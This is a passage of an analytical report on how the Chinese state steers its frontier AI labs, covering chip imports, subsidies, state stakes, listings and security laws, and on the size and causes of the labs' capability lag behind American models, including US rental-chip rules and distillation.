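The draft would not affect the easiest kind of foreign business, serving customers who only send requests online. Chinese models handled about half of OpenRouter's traffic in the week of 5 October, 86.7 trillion of 172 trillion tokens. But World Journal reports that labs' foreign revenue has not grown as fast as usage. Some of the customers the labs might want next, such as companies that insist on running a model on their own machines, could get an unpublished model only under a licence. Alibaba's planned models would all be above the size limit, so any such sale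 would require an application.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* cites Chinese analysts who say the catalogue won't impede international exchange, because companies can still export restricted technology lawfully. The ministry has also promised automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources. But a lab might get a licence for a joint project within days while the researcher who should lead it waits for permission to travel. The travel limits could be the greater obstacle to research partnerships, because they have no published deadline, criteria or appeal process.

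Travel limits may also put off researchers whom the labs want to recruit from abroad. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, scientists who return to China may lose the freedom to leave again. Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. The government argues that a senior researcher who leaves can take years of unpublished work to a competitor, a risk that travel limits reduce for staff already in China.

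So far the limits have not stopped people from returning. The recruiters who spoke to the Financial Times in 2026 had seen such moves increase, even though DeepSeek's passport rule had been public since 2025. Without that rule, even more researchers might have moved. The wider limits became public only in May 2026, too late to influence the decisions of people who had already accepted jobs.

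## How the state steers labs through chips, computing and money

Chinese officials control which foreign chips the labs may import but have no documented right to choose a private lab's research. In November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because officials had not approved large-scale imports, two people told Reuters (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so these chips have about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output. The state also subsidises labs, invests in them and buys from them.

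### From the H20 to the H200

Officials influence chip purchases mainly through unpublished instructions, known in China as window guidance. In July 2025, soon after Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that in September officials told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

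Reuters reported in November 2025 that state-funded data centres faced a stricter rule requiring them to use domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

Chinese officials relaxed their position on Nvidia's H200 in July 2026, when they told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and total approvals might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials intended the chips for training and wanted companies to prioritise Chinese chips for inference. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as temporary relief for training, with self-sufficiency still the goal. The terms support that reading,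 because Huawei's chips are weakest at training.

Few Nvidia H200 chips have reached China. In mid-July a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent received their first 10,000 each in August (relayed by Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). James reports that the planning commission approves each purchase. The US licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most must stay outside the mainland.

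### What applies in December 2026

China has not published a general ban on Nvidia chips for private companies, so its policy in early December has to be inferred from news reports.

| Purchase | Official position | What companies have obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI chips for state-funded data centres | Prohibited | Case-by-case decisions for projects already well advanced in 2025 |
| H200s for private companies | Case-by-case approval, no large-scale imports | About 10,000 each for several internet companies |
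| RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards | No confirmed approval for bulk purchases | Orders for millions, few deliveries |
| Other Nvidia gaming and workstation cards | Guidance against the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025 | More than 1 million cards of all types in 2026 |

The last row suggests that officials do not enforce all their guidance or have quietly dropped some of it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* lists the RTX Pro 6000D among the main cards Chinese companies have been buying, although regulators had told some of the largest buyers to stop ordering it.

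The H200 now also faces an obstacle on the American side. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, it had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter to 25 October. Some of those chips may not have entered the mainland, and Chinese officials could still release the stock in Hong Kong.

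Supply is the immediate problem for the RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia unveiled in September. The industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others to report how many they planned to buy and signalled that it might allow the purchases, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). By early December Chinese companies had ordered more than 10 million, though officials might still refuse bulk purchases (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*). But Nvidia expected to deliver only tens of thousands over the following months, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. Official approval will matter much more once Nvidia can make the cards in volume.

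### Cheap power and computing vouchers

Subsidies give companies a reason to choose domestic chips without an order to do so. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half, but only for data centres that used domestic chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had complained that Chinese chips cost more to power.

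DeepSeek could benefit from such an offer because it is building its large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round*. There is no public record that it does. If its 160,000 planned chips each draw 1.5 kilowatts, about as much as each chip in Huawei's 384-chip system, the site would use 2.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about 1 billion yuan a year, and a half-price deal would save 500 million. The chips would cost 40 billion yuan at recent prices. Cheap power makes up for some of the chips' inefficiency, but the saving is too small to decide whether DeepSeek can afford the project.

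Cities also issue vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for rented computing power.

| Scheme | Amount | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, 2025 | 600 million yuan for computing, 300 million for using models, 100 million for data | Local companies developing or applying AI |
| Shenzhen | Up to 500 million yuan a year for training | Companies renting computing power to train large models; generally up to half the contract, with a limit of 10 million yuan |
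| Hangzhou | Up to 250 million yuan a year | Mainly smaller local companies |

Shenzhen's voucher limit of 10 million yuan would buy 40 Ascend 950DTs. That amount is useful to a start-up fine-tuning a model but trivial for DeepSeek, which raised about 156.5 billion yuan in 2026. Vouchers therefore do more to spread AI through the economy than to influence frontier labs.

The central government also guides where computing power is located. Since 2022 its "East Data, West Computing" programme has encouraged companies to build data centres in eight regional hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap electricity. State telecoms companies also build large computing clusters and rent them out. A lab that rents from a new state-funded data centre will get domestic chips, even if it would prefer foreign ones.

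Research grants leave labs more choice, because companies decide whether to compete for the tasks that ministries set. In July 2026 seven ministries opened competition for 24 tasks in six fields, including AI, humanoid robots and computing power. They said they would judge applicants on technical ability and commercial prospects rather than company size or patents, according to *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다* (민, 2026).

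### State money in each lab

The most prominent state investor is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, set up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. State banks and local governments provide much more. Bank of China alone promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan over five years, though that covers loans and other finance for the whole supply chain.

| Lab | State investment | Documented decision rights |
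|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | National AI fund, China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities | Votes for the AI fund only, on a stake of about 0.3% |
| Moonshot AI | China Mobile; reportedly the AI fund | None made public |
| Z.ai | Funds from several cities | Votes attached to their shares |
| MiniMax | Reportedly a Shanghai state investment group | No special rights made public; one share class holds at least 70% of most votes |
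| Qwen (Alibaba) | 1% of a media subsidiary | A director of that subsidiary |
| Seed (ByteDance) | 1% of a mainland subsidiary | One of that subsidiary's three directors |

At DeepSeek, state money has grown much faster than state voting power. The state's share of new funding rose from 2% in the first round to 27% in the second, according to media reports relayed by 刘. China Telecom holds about 0.5% of DeepSeek through the second-round partnership, and CITIC Securities holds about 1.3%. Only the AI fund kept its votes. It is also exempt from the five-year lock-up, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. No report mentions a board seat or a veto.

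Liang could dictate terms because so many investors wanted shares. DeepSeek vetted them, gave them limited information and hardly negotiated, 世界新聞網 reports. Some state investors stayed out because they would not accept the partnership structure.

Moonshot's terms are less clear. China Mobile and Tsinghua Capital joined its $2 billion round in May 2026, according to iAfrica's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation*. 민 reports that the national AI fund was a main investor in its $3.5 billion round in July. Neither article gives the size of the state's stakes or mentions any special rights.

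Z.ai took the most money from local governments. In March 2025 investors owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in a total of 1.8 billion yuan, and two Shanghai state companies agreed to add 1 billion that July. Cities usually make such investments to attract offices, jobs and tax revenue. They can therefore influence where a lab expands, but that doesn't amount to control over which model it builds next.

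The state's 1% stakes in ByteDance and Alibaba subsidiaries, often called golden shares, give it more formal power than its larger investments in the start-ups. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology and appointed one of its three directors. ByteDance has said the stake concerns licences for its Chinese media services. The Alibaba stake, reported in 2023, is also in a media subsidiary. One director can raise objections and pass on official views but cannot outvote the others. There is no evidence that either director takes part in decisions about ByteDance's Seed division or Alibaba's Qwen.

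### Stock-market listings

Listings give officials more power over a lab than most of their shareholdings do, because a company cannot list without regulatory clearance. The government now presses companies to give up offshore structures before listing. To comply, Moonshot is buying back investors' shares in its Cayman Islands holding company so that they can reinvest in its Chinese one, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*. StepFun, another Chinese AI developer, has already done the same. MiniMax listed with its Cayman structure intact in January 2026, before the policy changed.

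DeepSeek plans to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. According to 刘, the company aims to submit its prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. It has reportedly hired CITIC Securities, a state-controlled broker that is also one of its investors, to prepare the offering. Until the listing is complete, Liang has a strong reason to avoid disputes with regulators.

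### Party organisations and meetings with leaders

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever at least three full members work. The Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for that organisation's activities. ByteDance and Alibaba have Party committees, and the start-ups are large enough that each probably has at least a branch.

Party organisations have different powers in state-owned and private companies. The Party constitution gives them a leading role in state-owned companies, where they discuss and decide major matters. In private companies, they are supposed to promote Party policy, guide and supervise legal compliance, and look after employees' interests, but they have no formal right to make business decisions. A Party secretary who is also a senior executive may have considerable informal influence, though outsiders can rarely observe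 it.

Meetings with leaders are better documented, but they reveal little about who makes which decisions. Liang attended a discussion with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. On 17 February he joined Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs, along with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, and Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma. The meetings gave Liang recognition and let officials state their priorities, but no public account records an instruction about DeepSeek's research.

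### The state and the military as customers

Government offices in Shenzhen and other cities began using DeepSeek's models within weeks of R1's release. State customers can influence products by requesting features and preferring domestic chips. This influence matters most for Z.ai, which has won contracts from state-owned enterprises. DeepSeek and Moonshot depend less on government buyers because they have many paying users elsewhere, including abroad.

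Documents also show that the military wants to use the labs' models. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen about a dozen tenders from that year in which units of the People's Liberation Army referred to DeepSeek, and only one that referred to Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle using DeepSeek's technology in February. This doesn't mean that DeepSeek sold its models to the military, because anyone can download the weights and a contractor can install them without the lab's help.

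In June 2025, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the military and the defence industry. Reuters could not verify these claims. Z.ai has been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025 because the US government says its research helps modernise China's military, which the company disputes. A lab that works directly for the military lets the state set part of its agenda. Public evidence does not show how much military work any of the six labs does.

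### What security laws can require

Three laws allow the authorities to demand a company's help:

- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work, in accordance with the law.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. Those bodies must follow "strict approval procedures".
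- The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give police and state security bodies technical support.

A lab could therefore have to hand over users' conversations or help investigators search its systems. Lawyers disagree about how much further the intelligence law goes, for example whether agents could make a lab build a back door into a model. The law is broadly worded and sets out no specific procedure for refusing a request. However, these laws cover assistance and information, and none lets an agency set a company's research programme.

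Regulators can also investigate labs. By early October 2026 they had opened a data-security inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to a report by The Information cited in The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. The Straits Times article doesn't give the grounds for the inquiry. It could affect both companies' plans to go public even if regulators find no violations.

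### How state institutes differ

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020, have public missions and depend heavily on government support. Private labs get their money from investors, a parent company's profits or their own sales.

These differences affect what the institutes work on. On the day DeepSeek released V4, the Beijing academy announced that its FlagOS software could run V4-Flash on more than eight types of chip, including those from Huawei, Hygon and Moore Threads, according to *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips*. A private lab that uses only two or three types has little reason to support that many, but the work helps the whole industry adopt domestic chips. The Shanghai laboratory also builds general models, and has put particular effort into testing for frontier risks and building models for scientific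 research.

Both institutes publish papers and release many of their models for download. Private labs also publish a lot, but they can stop when secrecy is more profitable, as Alibaba did when it withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. The institutes have less commercial reason for secrecy, but officials have more direct control over their budgets and leaders. The institutes also train people who move to the private labs. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, earlier led the Beijing academy's Wu Dao project, which produced some of China's first very large models.

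### When labs and officials want different things

Some observers hold that private labs largely choose their own research. Others argue that the labs are independent only while it suits the Party. Only cases where a lab and the Party want different things can show which view is right. Liang's promise to put basic research and AGI ahead of quick profits, reported in The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, doesn't help because it is compatible with Beijing's ambitions. The cases below are more informative.

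| Decision | The lab's preference | Officials' preference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 imports, 2026 | Large purchases | Limited reliance on US chips | About 10,000 each for several companies |
| DeepSeek's R2, 2025 | A successful training run | Training on Ascend | Tried Ascend, then went back to Nvidia |
| DeepSeek's first funding round, 2026 | Control for Liang | At one point, for the AI fund to lead the round | The fund took about 0.3% |
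| Moonshot's ownership, 2026 | Cayman holding company | Mainland company | Moonshot is moving to the mainland |

Officials got their way on imports and company structure, where companies need their approval. They did not get their way on the chips used to train R2, but they seem to have only encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend, and they let it return to Nvidia when the attempt failed. The funding case is harder to interpret because nobody has explained why the AI fund scaled down its plans. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) presents the result as strengthening Liang's control, but the fund may have had its own reasons for investing less.

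None of the four cases is a dispute over what to research, and there is no public record of officials ordering any of the six labs to start or stop a research project. This is only moderate evidence that the labs choose their own research, because officials could give such an order in private and a lab might drop an idea before anyone objected.

The case for the other view rests on what officials could do. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after Jack Ma had publicly criticised them. Private ownership and commercial success did not protect Ant. The frontier labs have no stronger legal protection, and they need official approval for more things, from chips to foreign travel. The state currently lets them choose their research but has not guaranteed that it will continue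 to do so. A serious conflict over research would test which view is right, but none has yet become public.

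## What speeds up and slows down the labs

In 2026 the best Chinese models were about as capable as American models released four to eight months earlier. By early December the lag had probably grown to between six and nine months. Loss of access to Nvidia chips, many of them rented abroad, explains that autumn's delays better than a lack of researchers or Chinese checks on new models.

### Measuring the lag

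The lag usually means the time since an American model first matched the best current Chinese one. To find it, analysts need a single score for models that took different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets one from a formula for how well a model should do on each test:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The index uses the values that best fit all the results at once.

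Epoch AI found that, by this measure, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag falls when a Chinese lab releases a strong model and grows until the next one. In July 2025, for example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 in March and OpenAI's o3 146.8 in April, so the lag was three to four months. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 came out that autumn and winter but scored about the same as Qwen3, and by the end of December the lag had passed eight months.

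Several groups measured the lag again in 2026. CAISI, a US government testing centre, assessed DeepSeek's V4-Pro in May, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the independent blogger scaling01 (2026), used early results to place Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the lag only in cyber skills, such as exploiting flaws in software.

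| Chinese model | Release | Skills tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | General | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | General | About 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | General | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | April and June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. On GPQA Diamond, a public science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Labs can train for well-known public tests, and the strongest models are so close to full marks on GPQA that it hardly separates them. Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis that gives a lot of weight to short programming and agent tasks. But in a simulated attack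 on a corporate network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Analysts also disagree about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI shows the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis shows it holding steady. UK AISI found a narrower gap in cyber skills than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap moves in cycles. An American lab makes an advance, such as models that reason before answering, and others work out how to copy it. Each time, open-weight models have needed about half as long to catch up as the time before. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*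 (2026) cites Stanford's figure of a 2.7% gap in scores, which does not convert directly into months.

K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth two months later, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports these scores and suggests that the lag could reach nine months. This forecast treats Barry's cyber result as a general one, but nine months is a plausible upper estimate. American models reached K3's level in February or March 2026, so the lag would have been nine to ten months by early December if no Chinese lab had improved on K3.

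Catching up with today's best model may take longer than the lag suggests. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, and scaling01 put Moonshot's K3 at about 155.5, with Moonshot gaining 13.8 points a year. At that rate, Moonshot would reach 174 around November 2027, a year after Anthropic.

### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies make up part of the difference by renting. Renting is their biggest source of American computing power, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore, but ByteDance also uses a cluster in Norway. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to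 Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data in suitcases full of hard drives because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and they planned to fly home with the finished model.

Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on foreign data centres, while other labs combine Nvidia and Chinese chips, the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA, a US government broadcaster.

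### The US rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, US export rules covered shipments of chips but not the service of renting out their computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give a company based in China, or one with a Chinese parent, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed in TFLOPS by the number of bits in each number:

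One H100: 989 × 16 = about 15,800

Threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of 750. Pretraining Z.ai's GLM-5 on 750 H100s in FP16 at 40% utilization would take about nine months. A lab could use that many chips to run experiments or serve a model, but not to pretrain a new flagship on a competitive schedule.

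National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule makes evasion harder by counting linked data centres as one and requiring authorisation for chips already installed abroad if their operator starts using them for restricted rentals. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, which choose videos or products for users, needs no licence, and this exemption could matter to ByteDance and Alibaba. Regulators would have to check that a cluster rented for recommendations is not also used to train language models.

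In guidance on 1 December, BIS told operators that already provide such services to get permission by 17 February 2027 if they want to continue. BIS will decide case by case, so the rule is not yet a complete ban, and it may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and had supported a bill that would have extended its powers.

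### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the model was behind schedule, Reuters reported on 26 November (via VOA), citing people familiar with the matter. One of them said the new US restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The rule is unlikely to have caused the whole delay. It had been in force for only a week, and operators had until February to get permission for existing services. Some may have cut off Chinese customers early. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now have spare capacity, which fits that explanation. A large training run can also be late for technical reasons, though Z.ai has not published any.

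Moonshot's major releases have come roughly six months apart. K3 came out in July 2026, so on that schedule the next flagship would arrive around January 2027. One anonymous source familiar with the company's operations said that in the worst case, if it loses all access to foreign computing power, the interval could grow to more than a year. If Moonshot's pace is proportional to its computing power, this implies that foreign data centres provide at least half of what it uses.

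### Training on American models' answers

In distillation, a lab sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. This is most useful in post-training, when a lab refines a pretrained model for particular tasks. Many developers distil models legitimately. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, uses the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access, for instance with false identities, to build models for a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction.

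American companies accuse several Chinese labs of doing this. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted efforts by Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot. OpenAI linked part of an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot. Anthropic also said that Alibaba had exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per message, that would be 151 billion tokens, which is half a percent of GLM-5's pretraining data but a large amount for post-training.

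Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. The Chinese government also rejects US claims that China extracts capabilities from American models. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these labs, so they have an interest in making this accusation, but they can also see traffic that outsiders cannot. Their message counts, even if accurate, don't show how much any model improved as a result.

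The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, gives the most specific estimate of the effect. According to 80,000 Hours, it estimates that distillation closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models and helps as much as having four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours also cites estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, which alone should put China about 13 months behind, but gives the actual lag as six and a half months. These figures imply that each doubling of the American advantage in computing power adds about three months to China's lag.

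Together, they attribute the entire difference between the expected lag and the actual one to distillation. This probably overstates its effect, because published research, efficient designs and following a proven path must also help. Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about August to October 2025. scaling01 considers distillation one possible reason, along with training aimed at popular tests and catching up being easier than leading.

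American labs made distillation harder during 2026. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and companies increasingly hide their models' full reasoning, which removes some of the most useful training material. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported that DeepSeek is having difficulty with these measures. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the defences would probably affect some labs' interim updates first, while limits on rented chips would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

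Post-training takes more and more computing power too, so the rental rule could slow both kinds of release. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing was about 5% in early 2024 and is projected to reach 55% by late 2026.

### Getting more from less computing

Mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models, save a great deal of arithmetic in training. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which implies about 36 trillion tokens:

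Sparse: 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion = 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Dense: 6 × 235 billion × 36 trillion = 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations

A dense model of the same size would have needed nearly 11 times as much arithmetic. It would also have been better, so the saving is smaller when comparing models of equal quality.

Attention methods that need less computation help most with long texts. In ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. For a prompt of 98,000 tokens, about the average in DeepSeek's recent operating data, that means 98,000 comparisons for the next token. GLM-5's attention makes only 2,048, about a 48th as many, plus a quick pass to choose which tokens to compare. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the method would save nothing. To take invented figures, suppose attention makes up 60% of all the arithmetic at 98,000 tokens and the method removes nine-tenths of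 that share. The total falls to 46% of what it was (40% + 6%), so the same chips can process about 2.2 times as many tokens.

American labs can use the same techniques. Epoch AI's speculative estimates suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about an eighth of the computing that xAI used for Grok 4. GPT-5 still scored higher, 150.0 to 147.4. If a new method doubles the output of every chip, a lab with ten times as many chips still has ten times the computing power. That ratio is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A richer lab can also test more ideas. Because Chinese labs publish many of their methods, American labs can adopt them without having to discover them.

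Efficiency helps explain how the labs stay within months of the frontier with so few chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. A lab can concentrate its chips on one good model and still have too few for experiments or for serving many users. Better models may ease the shortage a little. Moonshot's K3 matched Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, according to scaling01, so Moonshot's engineers can use their own model to get more out of scarce hardware.

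### What caused each delay or gain

| Event | Best-supported explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's failed R2 training run, 2025 | Problems with Huawei chips that officials had encouraged it to use | Anonymous sources |
| Limited capacity for DeepSeek V4, 2026 | Too few Huawei chips | DeepSeek's own statement |
| Few H200s in mainland China, 2026 | Chinese import policy, with US licensing also a factor | Anonymous sources, a US official |
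| Smaller lag in mid-2026 than at the end of 2025 | Rented chips, efficient designs and distillation | Indirect |
| Late GLM-5.5, November 2026 | Probably less access to rented chips | Anonymous sources |
| Longer intervals at Moonshot | Possible loss of rented chips | One anonymous source's forecast |

Chips are a factor in every row, but US policy causes only part of the shortage, because Chinese officials are also holding up the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. With 20,000 of them, about 3% of the stock, a lab could pretrain a model like GLM-5 in roughly ten days at 40% utilization in FP16. Beijing could therefore replace much of the lost foreign computing power by letting these chips in.

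China's checks on the models themselves seem to slow the labs much less. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the new export registration within six days, and none of the documented delays at the frontier labs involves a domestic filing.

No source attributes a delayed model to a lack of researchers, but Chinese labs are small. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to Qian, who also argues that the chip shortage makes it harder to recruit researchers from the United States because it would leave them less able to try out ideas. Staffing may therefore slow the labs without causing them to miss release dates. Anthropic describes the Chinese labs' researchers as world-class and says a lack of computing power holds them back. Anthropic wants tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, but the other evidence supports it on this point. China's plentiful electricity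 makes inefficient chips cheaper to run but doesn't provide more of them.

### Will the curbs widen the gap for good?

Most observers expect 2027 to start badly for the Chinese labs. Chan thinks the gap with the leading American models will widen in the near term. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the chip rule and the measures against distillation amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term, The Straits Times reports. A lab that lost half its computing power would fall about three months further behind, by the rough rule that doubling computing power moves a lab three months ahead.

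They disagree more about what happens afterwards. RAND and Anthropic see computing power as a lasting American advantage, provided Washington enforces its controls. RAND says the controls have already slowed China substantially, despite gaps in enforcement. But Zhang Yi, founder of the Chinese research firm iiMedia, expects the rule to speed up the adoption of domestic chips and says the shift will become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software work well together. Chen also calls the restrictions a huge boost for domestic replacements. Chan says the labs may fall further behind at first but become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

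Release dates in 2027 will provide some evidence of whether the curbs are doing lasting damage. It would be a sign that they are if GLM-5.5 slips past the first quarter, or if Moonshot has no new flagship by July, a year after K3. The best measure would be the lag behind American labs on the day each new Chinese flagship comes out, because the lag always grows between releases. If it rose from about five months to eight or ten over several releases, the curbs would probably be having a lasting effect, unless American labs had sped up.

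Zhang's view would gain support if DeepSeek trained V5 from scratch on Huawei chips and released it no further behind the leading models than V4-Pro was. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers' systems. A single success would show that the chips work, but not that Huawei, whose output is still small, can make enough for every lab.

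That shortage makes a wider gap in 2027 more likely than a quick recovery. Moving to domestic chips can still weaken one American restriction, because a rule on foreign data centres doesn't affect a lab that trains in China on Huawei hardware. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines would continue to affect that lab for as long as Huawei and its suppliers need to get them from abroad.
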